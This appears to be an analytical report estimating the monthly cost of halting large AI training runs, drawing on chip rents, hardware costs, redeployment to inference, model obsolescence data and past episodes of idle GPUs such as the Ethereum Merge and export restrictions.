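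Hourly prices point to a loss in the upper half of the range. Narahari gives a median on-demand price of $7.98 an hour for a B300, the GPU in these racks, in August 2026. If customers would otherwise have rented the chips 70% of the time at that price, a gigawatt of idle chips would lose $1.9 billion in a month. At the $10.85 that EconoTimes reported in late November, the loss would be $2.6 billion.

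Prices in two contracts with frontier developers are further apart. Cape Fear Advisors calculates that SpaceX rents chips to Anthropic for about $5.27 per GPU-hour and to Google for about $11.46. Both customers can leave with 90 days' notice after an initial period, so the length of the commitment does not explain the difference. Prices also vary with the type of chip, the signing date and the customer's credit, and the low, middle and high cases do not separate these factors.

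The cases above count only the power available to computing equipment, but a "gigawatt" can also mean the power for a whole facility, including cooling. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, used it that way in October when he said a gigawatt of AI infrastructure brings in $40 billion a year. IREN's facilities need 1.6 megawatts in total for each megawatt of computing equipment. At that ratio, a one-gigawatt facility would hold about 300,000 chips, and the middle case would fall from $1.6 billion a month to $1.0 billion. CoreWeave doesn't disclose whether its price of $40 million per megawatt refers to computing equipment or the whole facility. The high case assumes computing equipment, so it is too low if the price refers to the whole facility.

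### Checking the rents against the cost of the hardware

The formula V(r + d)/12 gives a second estimate that does not rely on rents. Narahari cites a Morgan Stanley estimate of $3.99 million for a GB300 rack with 72 GPUs. A gigawatt would need about 6,700 of these racks, costing $27 billion excluding the network that connects them. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* gives a similar $30 billion for a gigawatt's computing hardware, plus $14 billion for buildings, power equipment and other costs.

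With r + d at 0.4, the $30 billion of hardware would have to earn $1.0 billion a month. The rest of the site, much of it mechanical and electrical systems, loses value more slowly. Those systems take up close to a third of total spending in a breakdown by the research firm Bernstein, reported in *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost*. Epoch AI multiplies the cost of facilities by 0.13 to get a yearly cost, which would add $0.15 billion a month. The total is about $1.15 billion a month for a gigawatt, or $240 million for 100,000 chips. Both figures fall between the low and middle cases.

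Epoch AI's own model gives a lower figure of $0.7 billion a month, or $8.5 billion a year, mainly because it multiplies the cost of servers and networks by 0.24 instead of 0.4. The 0.24 factor spreads the cost, including a return on the investment, evenly over the equipment's life, while the formula assigns more of the cost to a chip's early months, when its rent is highest. Epoch AI's average therefore understates what a halt would cost at a new site and overstates it at an old one. The model's cost would rise to about $1.1 billion a month ($13 billion a year) if the computing equipment lasted three years, and fall to about $0.6 billion a month ($7 billion a year) if it lasted seven.

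If rents in late 2026 are higher than the cost of the hardware requires, the likely reason is that installed and powered chips are scarce. Someone who wants the same capacity next month can't get it just by buying racks, because they also need a building and electricity, and Newkirk and colleagues report waits of four to seven years for new gas turbines. An installed chip can therefore be worth more than a new one in a box, and V should be the higher figure.

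Running the formula in reverse gives a rough test of each case. In the middle case, the site earns about $19.4 billion a year after electricity. Dividing by 0.4 gives a value of about $49 billion, close to Epoch AI's estimated construction cost of $44 billion. In the high case, the site would be worth almost $99 billion, more than twice its cost. Buyers are unlikely to pay that much, since they can expect short-term prices to fall faster than 30% a year as new sites open. The high case may be accurate for a month in late 2026, but multiplying it by 12 or 24 would exaggerate the cost of a longer halt.

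### Which input matters most

The price of a chip-hour has by far the largest effect, since the high case is more than four times the low one. Doubling the price of electricity would change the middle case by only 3%. If customers would have used and paid for the chips 70% of the time instead of all the time, the middle case would be about 30% lower.

If an estimate starts from the cost of hardware, the choice of r + d matters most. A gigawatt's $30 billion of hardware would have to earn $0.75 billion a month if r + d is 0.3 a year, and $1.25 billion if it is 0.5. If an estimate starts from rents, d does not affect the first month's cost. It matters only for a halt of many months, because the rents lost later would have been lower.

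Higher hardware prices will probably make idle months more expensive for fleets installed in 2027. Narahari cites an estimate by The Information that a 17% price increase would add at least $5 billion to the hardware cost of a one-gigawatt site. At 0.4 of hardware cost per year, that adds about $170 million to the cost of an idle month. Next-generation Vera Rubin racks would raise it further. Morgan Stanley estimates that they cost $7.8 million each, or about $108,000 per GPU, so each GPU would have to earn $3,600 a month, compared with $1,850 in a GB300 rack. But each newer GPU also does more work, so the cost of idling a given amount of computing power would rise by less.

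## How does the loss depend on what is halted, and by whom?

The monthly losses calculated so far apply only if idle chips can do no other work, but most training halts would leave them plenty. A developer that stops training can use its chips to serve customers or rent them to someone else. It then loses only the drop in the chips' rent, which depends mainly on how many other developers stop at the same time and whether chipmakers keep selling newer chips.

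| What stops | Obsolescence | Rents on existing chips | Permitted work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training by one developer or joint project | Continues | Hardly change | Anything, including training by rivals who rent the chips |
| All large training | Continues, perhaps more slowly | Fall at first | Inference, small training runs, other computing |
| All large training and chip production | Nearly stops until production resumes | Fall at first, then probably rise | Inference, small training runs, other computing |
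| All large clusters | Continues if chipmakers keep producing | Nothing inside the clusters, more outside them | None inside the clusters |

### What halt proposals would let chips do

The best-known proposals would leave existing chips running. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from advanced technology, published an open letter whose signatories asked developers to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. They did not ask anyone to switch off finished models or stop making chips.

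Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published a much stricter draft of an international agreement in November 2025. It would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ operations and require monitoring of every cluster larger than the equivalent of 16 H100s. Chips in monitored facilities could still run existing models, and chipmakers could keep making chips under supervision.

An H100 working at 40% of its rated speed does about 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, so 1,000 of them would reach a limit of 10²⁴ operations in about a month. A cluster of 100,000 would reach it in seven hours. The owner of a large cluster would therefore have to use it for something other than large training runs almost all of the time.

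### How much of a developer's computing is training?

Developers rarely disclose how they divide their computing between research and development (R&D) and inference. Most of the estimates below rest on press reports about their spending.

| Developer | Period | R&D | Inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | 69% | 31% |
| OpenAI | 2025 | About half | About half |
| Anthropic | 2025 | 60% | 40% |
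| Anthropic | First half of 2026 | Most | Less than a third |

In 2024 OpenAI spent $3 billion on training compute, $1 billion on research compute and $1.8 billion on inference, according to reports Epoch AI collected. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives a roughly even split for 2025, though Epoch AI used 40% for inference in a separate estimate of OpenAI's profits. Epoch AI puts Anthropic's 2025 spending at $4.1 billion for R&D and $2.7 billion for inference.

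The most recent figures are also the most reliable, because they come from the prospectus Anthropic filed in October 2026 for its initial public offering. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026) reports that the company's compute bill was $8.9 billion for the first half of the year, with less than a third going to serving customers.

Besides the final training runs that produce finished models, R&D includes experiments at various scales, generating synthetic data and training models that are never released. Denain and Wu (2026) found that final runs took up a minority of R&D compute at two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, based on documents the companies published when they listed their shares. If that also holds for the largest American developers, a ban on final runs alone would free at most about a third of a developer's chips. The developer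 might choose to free more, because some experiments would lose their purpose if no large run could follow them.

### Moving chips from training to inference

To move a training cluster to inference, engineers divide it into small groups of chips, each with enough memory to hold a finished model. They load the model into every group and send customers' requests to whichever group is free. The groups hardly need to communicate, so the fast network that makes a training cluster expensive adds little to the revenue the chips can generate.

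A developer can also hand a whole cluster to someone else. In May 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, a data center in Memphis that xAI had used for its own models, and part of Colossus 2. Colossus 1 has the computing power of about 300,000 H100s, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). SpaceX, which now owns xAI, receives $1.25 billion a month for the two. Its prospectus, quoted in Willison (2026), describes capacity ramping up over May and June, so the handover took about two months.

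The Colossus deal suggests that one developer could halt training without losing much rental income. OpenAI, the largest user among the frontier developers, had 10% to 15% of the world's operational AI computing power at the end of 2025. About half of that went to R&D, so halting all of its R&D would have put 5% to 7% of the world's capacity on the market. If OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI had all halted theirs, they would have released perhaps 10% to 15%. But the most eager customers might be rivals who want the chips for their own training, which would defeat much of the halt's purpose.

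Some developers could switch more easily than others. Anthropic has software that assigns each job to whichever of its Amazon, Google, Nvidia or AMD chips suits it best, according to *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026). The company says this took years of significant investment. A developer whose inference software runs on only one kind of chip would need longer to start using another kind.

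Older training chips are usually good enough for inference. *What happens to old AI chips?* (Ma, 2025) quotes the research firm Alpine Macro, which argues that more chips can substitute for better ones in this work. The firm also estimates that newer software has made the A100 two to three times as fast as at launch.

Moving chips from training to inference works less well when the inference is for AI agents. The world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year while raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. Recent chips are therefore probably much better at running agents than their raw speed suggests, so H100s released from training would add less capacity for agents than their operations per second suggest.

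### How much could the market absorb?

If every frontier developer stopped training at once, far more chips would need other uses. OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and xAI together used the equivalent of about 6.1 million H100s in December 2025, based on the sum of Epoch AI's median estimates. That was 38% of the roughly 16 million in operation worldwide. If the five companies used half to two-thirds of their computing for R&D, stopping all R&D would have freed 19% to 26% of the world's capacity. Stopping only final training runs would have freed less than half as much.

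The calculations below use 20% for a halt to all frontier R&D and 10% for a halt to final runs. The true shares may be higher by now, because OpenAI and Anthropic have been increasing their spending on compute three- to fourfold a year.

If 20 chips in every 100 leave training and join the 80 already doing other work, the supply for that work rises by 25%. If 10 leave and join the other 90, it rises by 11%. When world capacity grows 2.6-fold a year, ordinary deliveries add 25% in less than three months and 11% in about six weeks. Customers absorbed increases of that size during 2026 while rents rose. In April, Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reported that even record spending was not buying enough computing to meet demand. In June, Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported that demand for tokens still appeared to be growing much faster than supply.

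But a halt would also remove some of the buyers who made the market tight. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI and Anthropic are the most likely cause of the shortage and of a roughly 30% rise in the price of a GPU-hour by May 2026.

How far rents would fall depends on the elasticity of demand, ε, which is the percentage by which customers increase their use of computing when its price falls by 1%. If supply for permitted work grows by a fraction x, the new rent as a share of the old one is

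P₁/P₀ = (1 + x)^(−1/ε)

| Elasticity | Fall in rent, final runs halted | Fall in rent, all frontier R&D halted |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 19% | 36% |
| 1 | 10% | 20% |
| 2 | 5% | 11% |

These falls are relative to what rents would have been without the halt, so rents could still rise if demand grows. An elasticity of one or less is quite possible. Total spending on computing has risen as its cost has fallen, which would suggest an elasticity above one if nothing else had changed, but models also improved over the same period and attracted new uses. A halt would stop most of that improvement.

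Redeployment may not help owners as a group. Suppose 100 chips rent for $1,000 a month each and 20 of them are training models. If a halt leaves those 20 idle, the owners lose $20,000 a month. If the owners rent them out for other work and the elasticity of demand is one, the rent on all 100 chips falls to $800. The owners then collect $80,000, so they still lose $20,000. Each owner still prefers $800 to nothing, and the other customers get 25% more computing for the same money. With an elasticity of 0.5, the owners would collect only $64,000, which is $16,000 less than if they had all left the 20 chips idle.

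### How far could rents fall before chips went idle?

Vladimir_Nesov, a commenter on the LessWrong forum, estimated in 2025 that data center rents could fall to "maybe 20-30%" of the level needed to recover construction costs before any data centers went idle. He was replying to Randaly's *Comments on "AI 2027"* (2025), a critique of a widely read scenario of rapid AI progress, and was considering a general AI slowdown rather than a mandatory halt. Nesov reasoned that owning and running a data center over its whole life costs only 10% to 20% more than building it, so even low rents would cover the running cost.

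On Nesov's own figures, running costs are only 9% to 17% of the lifetime total, so his 20% to 30% includes a margin for the owner. More recent costings give similar shares:

- Operating expenses come to about 11% of the yearly cost of the one-gigawatt site that Epoch AI modeled ($0.9 billion of $8.5 billion).
- Carpinelli and colleagues' 72-GPU rack costs $4.5 million to deploy. Recovering that over six years with a 10% return takes about $1.03 million a year, and running the rack takes another $0.2 million, or 16% of the total.
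- An H100 that cost $40,000 and spends 70% of its time rented out has to earn about $1.50 an hour over six years to give the same return. The $0.40 running cost is 21% of the combined $1.90.

Rents could therefore fall a little further than Nesov suggested. An H100's rent would have to drop by 85% from its October 2026 level of $2.74 to reach $0.40. Even the largest fall in the table above, 36%, would leave it at $1.75. So as long as the rules permit other work, few chips would stand idle for lack of customers, except old chips at sites short of electricity.

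Randaly objected that Nesov had ignored the time needed to negotiate leases or go through bankruptcy, as well as hardware too specialized for other work. He also pointed out that cheap chip-hours do not help a company that owns its chips, since it would not earn enough to replace them. Nesov answered that he was estimating the lowest market price, which could hold even if many owners went bankrupt. The delays Randaly described matter more for short halts. If finding a tenant takes two months, as the Colossus handover did, the owner earns no rent during a two-month halt.

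Nesov also argued against storing chips to make them last longer, because an hour on today's GPUs might be worth only a fifth to a tenth as much in several years. H100 on-demand prices have fallen 28% a year since 2023, and at that rate a drop that large would take five to seven years.

### When chip production stops as well

Randaly argued that if nobody bought new data center GPUs, progress in GPUs would stop or even reverse, because factories would close and their staff's know-how would be lost. A ban on production would have the same effect, so existing chips would almost stop becoming obsolete.

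Chipmakers and their suppliers would bear most of the loss from such a ban, while owners of existing chips could gain a lot. Suppose a chip earns $8,000 a year after running costs and has five years left. If its owner wants a 10% return and expects rents to fall at a continuous rate of 30% a year, the chip is worth about $17,300 under the monthly-cost formula for chips with limited lives. If rents stayed level, it would be worth about $31,500, or 82% more. Chips released from training would lower rents at first, but total capacity would no longer grow, so any further growth in demand would raise rents again.

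Wear would also start to matter. Owners who could not buy replacements would run their chips until they failed, so a year switched off might add a year to the end of a chip's working life. If rents stayed level, an owner who lost the first year's rent but gained a seventh year's would recover 56% of the lost rent's value at a 10% discount rate, compared with 7% in the earlier example, where rents fell by 30% a year.

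The benefit would end when production resumed, or earlier if buyers expected it to resume soon. Chip designers could keep working during the ban, so the first new chips afterward might be much better than anything already installed.

### When every large cluster goes dark

If a government ordered all large clusters to switch off, their owners would lose the full rent on the chips. At $1,350 a month per H100, the loss would be about $8.3 billion a month for the 6.1 million H100 equivalents that the five developers used at the end of 2025. If inference could continue and only the half used for R&D stood idle, the loss would be about $4.1 billion a month. Both figures would be larger for today's fleets.

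A full shutdown would cost more than the rent on the chips, because finished models earn far more than that rent. Forlini reports that Anthropic spent $5.6 billion on compute in the second quarter of 2026 and took in $11.6 billion of revenue. If less than a third of that compute served customers, as in the first half of the year, each dollar spent serving them brought in more than six dollars. Switching off inference would cost Anthropic that revenue, and its customers would lose whatever the service was worth to them beyond its price.

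Chips not covered by the halt would become much more valuable. Customers would bid for time on small clusters and on hardware in other countries, so some owners would profit from the halt.

### How fast trained models lose value

A developer that halts alone puts its models at greater risk than its chips. Zhang and colleagues studied sales on OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers can buy access to almost any company's models, and found that a frontier version's share of revenue halves within twelve weeks. They reconstructed weekly sales of 358 model versions from 41 developers between February 2024 and October 2026, using 437 archived copies of the site and OpenRouter's own data service.

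After a year, the median frontier version had about 4% of its share left. Zhang and colleagues examined the decline in 28 frontier versions that were still on sale after a year. Newer versions from rival developers accounted for 84% of the decline, the developer's own newer versions for 14%, and price changes for almost none.

Rivals' 84% share of the decline is less certain than the decline's speed. With only 28 versions, the 95% interval runs from 63% to 112%. The share can exceed 100% because other changes partly offset the loss. The method also assumes that a group of older models keeps a constant appeal. If that group includes only models at least a year old, rivals' share drops to 53%. A different definition of "frontier" gives about two-thirds. Rivals remain the main cause in all of these estimates.

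OpenRouter's customers can switch models unusually easily, by editing one line of code, and the data exclude large companies with negotiated contracts and the model developers' own apps, such as ChatGPT. Even on OpenRouter, how quickly models lose share depends on the task. Frontier models lost half their share of programming work in nine weeks and half their share of role-play in 29 weeks, but none of their share of translation.

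A version's revenue can also stay nearly level while its market share falls. The market on OpenRouter grew about twelvefold over a typical frontier version's first year, so the revenue of the median version still on sale at the end of that year had fallen only 8%. If the market had grown only as fast as the largest developers' revenue, the median version's revenue would have fallen 67% to 78%.

### Halting alone and halting together

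At the average rate that Zhang and colleagues found, a developer's newest model would have about a fifth of its original share left after a six-month halt. The model would have lost that share to rivals even without a halt, but the developer would normally have released a successor to win customers back. The halt costs the developer that successor's revenue.

The developer would still have some capability to build on after the halt. Zhang and colleagues estimate that the capability a developer carries into its next models loses 39% to 50% of its value a year, compared with 96% for a single version.

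The developer would still have to pay for its computing. Anthropic has committed to spend between $542 billion and $567 billion on future compute and infrastructure, but Kahn (2026) points out in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that its customers can leave at any time. Subletting would recover much of the rent while compute was scarce, but it would not bring the customers back. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) concludes from the prospectus that Anthropic would slow frontier AI development only as part of an industry-wide effort.

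If all developers halted together, nobody would release the newer models that take customers away. In the model that Zhang and colleagues fit to their data, a version loses share at the rate

θ(1 − s)g

where θ measures how strongly customers respond to capability, s is the version's own share and g is the rate at which rivals improve. If every company with proprietary models stops, the rate becomes θs₀g, where s₀ is the share of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Suppose a version has 10% of the market and open-weight models have 20%. Its share would then decline at 0.2/0.9, or 22%, of the usual rate, and would take about a year to halve instead of twelve weeks.

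That estimate assumes open-weight developers keep improving at the usual pace. Their best models have trailed the best closed ones by about four months since January 2026, according to Epoch AI, so they could catch up early in a long halt that did not cover them. After that, customers might leave the halted developers faster than the formula implies. If the halt covered open-weight training too, this source of decline would disappear.

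If only one developer halts training, it can rent out its chips at close to the old price but will probably lose customers for its models. If all developers halt, they keep most of their customers, but rents fall for all chip owners, including those who never trained a frontier model.

### The owner's loss and society's loss

When a chip stops training models, its owner loses rent. Society loses the benefit of the training, minus any harm it would have done, and gains the value of whatever the chip does instead. The chip's purchase price doesn't affect either loss, because it has already been spent whether or not the chip keeps training.

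In the earlier example, 20 chips that had each rented for $1,000 a month moved to other work, and the rent on all 100 fell to $800. The owners lost $20,000 a month, but most of that went to customers through lower prices. Customers valued the extra work at about $17,900, since the first additional chip was worth $1,000 to them and the last $800. If the halted training had been worth its rent, society lost about $2,100, roughly a tenth of what it would have lost if the chips had stood idle. If the training had been worth less than $17,900 to society, moving the chips was a gain.

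When one developer halts alone, much of its lost revenue goes to rivals. Its customers get newer models from those rivals, so society loses much less than the developer does.

A joint halt reverses this, because developers lose fewer customers to one another but buyers miss the improvements new models would have brought. Zhang and colleagues find that the price of AI of a given quality falls by about 71% a year, almost entirely because new models offer more for the money. A halt to all large training would slow that decline sharply, though cheaper computing would offset some of the loss.

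Zhang and colleagues' estimates also suggest that training is worth more to the market than to the developer. A better model takes about 75 cents of profit from rivals for every dollar of benefit it gives buyers beyond what they pay. The other 25 cents is a gain to society that the developer does not receive. On that basis, the rent lost during a halt would understate society's loss. But the calculation counts only profits, buyers' benefits and the cost of computing, not any harm a dangerous model might do.

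A halt at a danger threshold is meant to prevent harm from further training. If the next training run would have done more harm than good, society loses only the permitted work that the idle chips could have done. If the warning was a false alarm, society also loses the benefits of the new models for as long as the halt delays them.

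## What has happened when many chips stood idle at once?

Large numbers of chips have stood idle several times since 2022. They lost most of their value when their main use disappeared or a government cut off their buyers, but not when customers were waiting for them. No case has combined a worldwide halt to training with strong demand for inference, so none directly shows what a training halt would cost.

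| Case | Chips or sum involved | Time unused | Prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethereum mining GPUs, September 2022 | About 20 million | Ethereum mining never resumed | Popular cards fell about 60% in the year before |
| Chinese AI data centers, 2025 | Up to 80% of new capacity | Unclear | H100 rents in China fell 58% from their peak |
| Microsoft's chips awaiting power, late 2025 | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | Rents rose over the following months |
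| Nvidia's H20s, April 2025 | $4.5 billion charge | More than three months for most | Nvidia wrote off most of the stock |
| H200s in Hong Kong, 2026 | About 600,000 | Probably up to ten months | Asking prices in mainland China tripled |

### Ethereum stops paying miners

Until September 15, 2022, people could earn ether, the currency of the Ethereum network, by mining, which meant competing to solve mathematical puzzles with GPUs. That day the network switched to proof of stake, in which people who lock up ether check the transactions instead. The switch, known as the Merge, immediately ended GPU mining on Ethereum.

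*GPU Prices leading up to the Ethereum Merge* (2022), a post on Gregable's personal blog, roughly estimates that 20 million GPUs had been mining ether. *Close to the metal*, a paper on the politics of computing, reports that Ethereum mining had at times accounted for as much as 35% of consumer demand for GPUs.

Many miners moved to smaller currencies that still used the old method. Kiffer, Skorik and colleagues (2023) estimate in *The PoW Landscape in the Aftermath of The Merge* that at the peak these networks took in at least 41% of the computing power that had been mining ether. More than five months later, 12% remained.

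The miners who moved earned very little. A mining network pays out a roughly fixed number of coins a day, however many people are mining, so doubling the computing power halves what each miner gets. This corresponds to an elasticity of one in the earlier formula for rents. *An Event Study of the Ethereum Transition to Proof-of-Stake* (2022) reports that mining rewards fell by about 84% on Ethereum Classic and 97% on Ravencoin within 24 hours. If coin prices held steady, computing power must have grown about sixfold on Ethereum Classic and more than thirtyfold on Ravencoin.

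These networks were far too small for the number of GPUs that arrived. Miners on Ethereum Classic could together earn about $0.5 million a day, compared with $22.1 million a day on Ethereum before the switch, according to *Cryptocurrencies on the road to sustainability*. By contrast, a halt to all frontier R&D would increase the supply of chips for other work by only about 25%, which would lower rents by 20% at the same elasticity.

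Most of the fall in card prices came before the Merge. Hashrate Index, which tracks the mining business, found that prices of three popular Nvidia cards fell by 60% or 61% between August 2021 and August 2022. Miners had known for years that the Merge was coming, and PC Gamer's *Reasons to be cheerful* reports that they mostly stopped buying cards as it approached, while some sold the ones they had. But cryptocurrency prices had also crashed, so the Merge explains only part of the fall. *Graphics Card Prices Tank in China Weeks After Ethereum Merge* (Young, 2022) reports that prices of top-end cards in China dropped by almost 40% around the time of the Merge.

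In an earlier shock, card prices fell by less than mining income. When China banned mining in 2021, the income from a given amount of Ethereum mining fell by 47% between May and June. Over June and July, Hashrate Index's figures imply that two of the cards lost about 25% of their price and the third about 19%. Buyers may have expected mining income to recover, and they could also sell the cards to gamers.

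Mining cards also had value to gamers, although Young reports that many gamers were reluctant to buy used ones. A gamer can plug such a card into a home computer, whereas most chips in large training clusters need a matching server. Resale would therefore be a worse outlet for idle training chips than it was for mining cards. Inference, however, would be a much better outlet than the small cryptocurrencies were for mining cards, because it already uses a large share of the world's AI chips.

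### Training centers without customers

China's data centers are the closest example of what happens when chips bought for training have to be put to other uses. In *China built hundreds of AI data centers to catch the AI boom*, Chen (2025) reported for MIT Technology Review that many of the new centers stood unused. Two Chinese news outlets had estimated that up to 80% of newly built computing capacity was idle.

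Investors had put many of these centers in remote regions with cheap electricity. Remote sites suit training because no customer is waiting for a reply. Then the Chinese developer DeepSeek released a strong model that anyone could download, and fewer companies wanted to train their own. Demand shifted toward inference, and inference customers prefer data centers near large cities because replies arrive sooner.

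In China, the rent on a server with eight H100s fell from a peak of about 180,000 yuan a month to 75,000, or from roughly $4.25 to $1.77 per chip per hour. H100 rents elsewhere had also roughly halved since late 2023, so the Chinese glut probably explains only a small part of the decline.

Some operators preferred to leave a center empty because the revenue from a few customers would not cover its electricity and maintenance. The owner of a remote training site could face the same choice in a halt. Rents would then have to cover the cost of keeping the building open, so some chips could stand idle even if customers would pay well above the chips' own running cost.

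In July 2025 Reuters reported that China's government-backed data centers were running at 20% to 30% of capacity, and that officials planned a national network to sell the spare computing power. By late 2026 Chinese technology companies were short of advanced chips. It's unclear how many of the underused centers have found customers, because the best chips can be scarce while badly located or outdated ones sit idle.

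Nobody banned training in China, so companies that still wanted to train models could rent the spare chips. Inexperienced investors had also built many of the centers in a hurry, and their clusters would have been harder to fill than a leading developer's. The Chinese centers suggest that even while demand for AI is growing, redeployment could take much longer at remote or poorly built sites than the two months it took at Colossus.

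### Chips waiting for electricity

Microsoft had customers for its idle chips but not enough power to run them. In late 2025 its chief executive, Satya Nadella, said the company could end up with "a bunch of chips sitting in inventory that I can't plug in", Tom's Hardware reported. He said this was already a problem for him and blamed a lack of "warm shells", meaning buildings with power and water ready for servers.

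Nadella didn't say how many chips were waiting or for how long. Microsoft's existing data centers kept working in the meantime. For scale, each GPU in a GB300 rack has to earn about $1,850 a month to justify its price, so a month's delay for 10,000 of them would cost about $18.5 million. Estimating the loss from market rents would overstate it, because rents also cover the powered space that Microsoft lacked.

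Demand stayed strong while Microsoft caught up. In January 2026, the company still had more demand than it could serve, according to VectorShift's summary of Microsoft's earnings call. In July, *Nadella sets a condition for the AI boom on CNN* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that Microsoft was allocating chips to its own Copilot assistant ahead of customers of Azure, its cloud service.

In the year to June 2026, Microsoft also nearly halved the time it took to put a newly arrived GPU to work in its largest regions. It cut the time for GB300s by about another 20% in the following quarter, according to *Q1 FY2027 · Earnings Call Transcript* (2026), although some capacity it had expected from other companies arrived late.

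Rents rose between October 2025 and April 2026, so the chips may even have entered service at a higher rent than they would have earned earlier. But Microsoft was lucky that rents rose, and it still lost the rent for the months the chips sat idle.

A short training halt with a fixed end date would resemble this case if the chips had no other use. The owner would lose some months of rent, and customers would be ready when the chips came back. But a halt would cost more because the powered buildings would also sit idle. Its end date might also depend on safety research that nobody could schedule, and then the owner could not sign up customers in advance as confidently as a company waiting for a grid connection.

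### Chips that a government bars from sale

A legal restriction cut Nvidia's H20 off from its intended customers, who still wanted it. Nvidia had designed the chip mainly for China, limiting its performance to comply with earlier US export rules. On April 9, 2025, the US government told the company that it would need a license to sell H20s there. Nvidia had already sold $4.6 billion of them that quarter but could not ship another $2.5 billion, and it expected to lose about $8 billion of sales in the next quarter (Nvidia, 2025).

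The $4.5 billion charge covered unsold stock and orders that Nvidia had promised to pay its suppliers for. It was based on what the goods cost Nvidia, so it shouldn't be added to the lost sales or read as the chips' market value. Nvidia had first expected to write off $5.5 billion, but it saved about $1 billion by reusing some of the materials, according to Fortune (2025). The owner of an installed cluster couldn't recover much this way.

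Nvidia told investors in May that the H20 "does not have a market outside of China", according to VectorShift's account of the earnings call. Bryson, an analyst quoted in Fortune, said buyers elsewhere would choose something better. If Nvidia had cut the H20's price far enough to attract them, it might have lost sales of its more profitable chips. A hyperscaler with a large idle cluster could similarly hesitate to rent it out very cheaply, because that might push down rents on its other chips.

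In the next quarter, Nvidia sold about $650 million of H20s to one customer outside China and reversed $180 million, or 4%, of its earlier charge (Nvidia, 2025). The US government began issuing licenses for sales to China in July, according to another report by Fortune (2025), but Nvidia still sold no H20s there that quarter.

The restriction applied to new sales, so H20s already installed in China could keep working. A training halt would instead restrict how anyone could use their chips, while leaving owners free to sell them. Nvidia's loss is closer to what chipmakers would suffer if a halt also banned production or new purchases.

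### The H200 stockpile in Hong Kong

A larger stock of a better chip, about 600,000 H200s, was in storage in Hong Kong in November 2026, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026), a Reuters report that relies on two unnamed people for the count. The H200 is a Hopper chip with more memory than the H100. The US had barred its export to China but began considering applications individually in January 2026. Beijing then withheld approval for large imports into mainland China.

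That count is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's sales. Even at $20,000 each, 600,000 chips would cost $12 billion. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products to China in the quarter that ended October 25, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). Unless the count is too high, the stock must have built up over several quarters or come partly through other sellers.

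Even so, the lost work could be substantial. At the H200's April rent of $3.15 an hour, 600,000 chips in use 70% of the time would earn about $0.9 billion a month after electricity. This is an upper estimate of the delay's cost, because the chips would first need servers, buildings and power, and rents would fall if so many arrived together.

Prices rose across the border in mainland China. By the end of October, a seller there was asking more than 6 million yuan (about $0.9 million) for a server with eight H200s, three times the price a year earlier. That is more than 750,000 yuan per chip, including its share of the server. A university's purchasing record from October lists two H200 cards at 437,350 yuan each, according to EconoTimes' *Hong Kong H200 Inventory Awaits Shipment* (2026). The server price is only an offer, and the university's record does not confirm delivery, so neither is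 a reliable guide to what 600,000 chips would sell for.

The import restriction and rising demand made H200s scarcer for Chinese companies. Several large internet companies still obtained about 10,000 each, and intermediaries brought in smaller amounts. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent also ordered more than three million units of a weaker Nvidia graphics card that US rules allow, worth over $35 billion at list prices. A halt that covered only some clusters could similarly raise the price of any hardware outside the rules.

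The stockpile may sit for much longer. Colette Kress, Nvidia's interim chief executive, said the company had stopped shipping licensed Hopper chips to China but did not explain why. In July, The Information had reported that Beijing might approve fewer than 200,000 H200s in total, a third of the reported stock. Officials were willing to let companies buy them for training but wanted Chinese processors to handle inference. A training halt would reverse those priorities, and companies could then use chips like these for inference.

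## Does rapid obsolescence make a long pause disproportionately expensive?

A long halt could destroy most of an AI fleet's value. Chips earn most when they are new, and each new generation lowers the rent on the ones before it. In Zeoli's example, an H100 brings in half of its six-year earnings in its first two years, so a two-year halt that began on delivery would cost the owner half of those earnings, and a five-year halt would leave only 12%. The owner also can't save the lost hours for later. According to the LessWrong estimate mentioned earlier, an hour on today's GPUs may be worth five to ten times less in several years.

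A long halt is expensive, but it is disproportionately expensive only if doubling its length more than doubles the cost. For chips that a company already owns, rapid obsolescence makes the later months of a halt cheaper than the early ones, so doubling the length less than doubles the cost. The cost can still grow disproportionately if new chips keep arriving during the halt.

### Chips the company already owns

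Let V be a chip's value when the halt begins, and let k be the rate at which its rent falls plus the yearly return on money. As in the monthly calculation, the chip earns kV a year at first. Adding up the discounted rent it would have earned over a halt of T years gives

∫₀^T kV·e^(−kt) dt = V(1 − e^(−kT))

The table uses a $20,000 chip and a k of 0.4, which combines rents falling at a continuous rate of 30% a year with a 10% return on money. It assumes the chip can do no other permitted work.

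| Length of halt | Share of value lost | Loss per chip | Cost of the final month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 10% | $1,900 | $610 |
| 6 months | 18% | $3,600 | $560 |
| 12 months | 33% | $6,600 | $450 |
| 24 months | 55% | $11,000 | $300 |
| 36 months | 70% | $14,000 | $200 |
| 60 months | 86% | $17,300 | $90 |

The first month of a pause costs about $660 and the 36th about $200. The later month costs less because the chip's rent would have fallen by nearly 60% by then anyway, and a dollar lost three years from now is worth about a quarter less than a dollar lost today. The total cost can't exceed V, because V is the sum of everything the chip will earn.

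The LessWrong estimate fits this pattern, because leaving a chip idle for an hour costs only a fifth as much when that hour of computing is worth a fifth as much.

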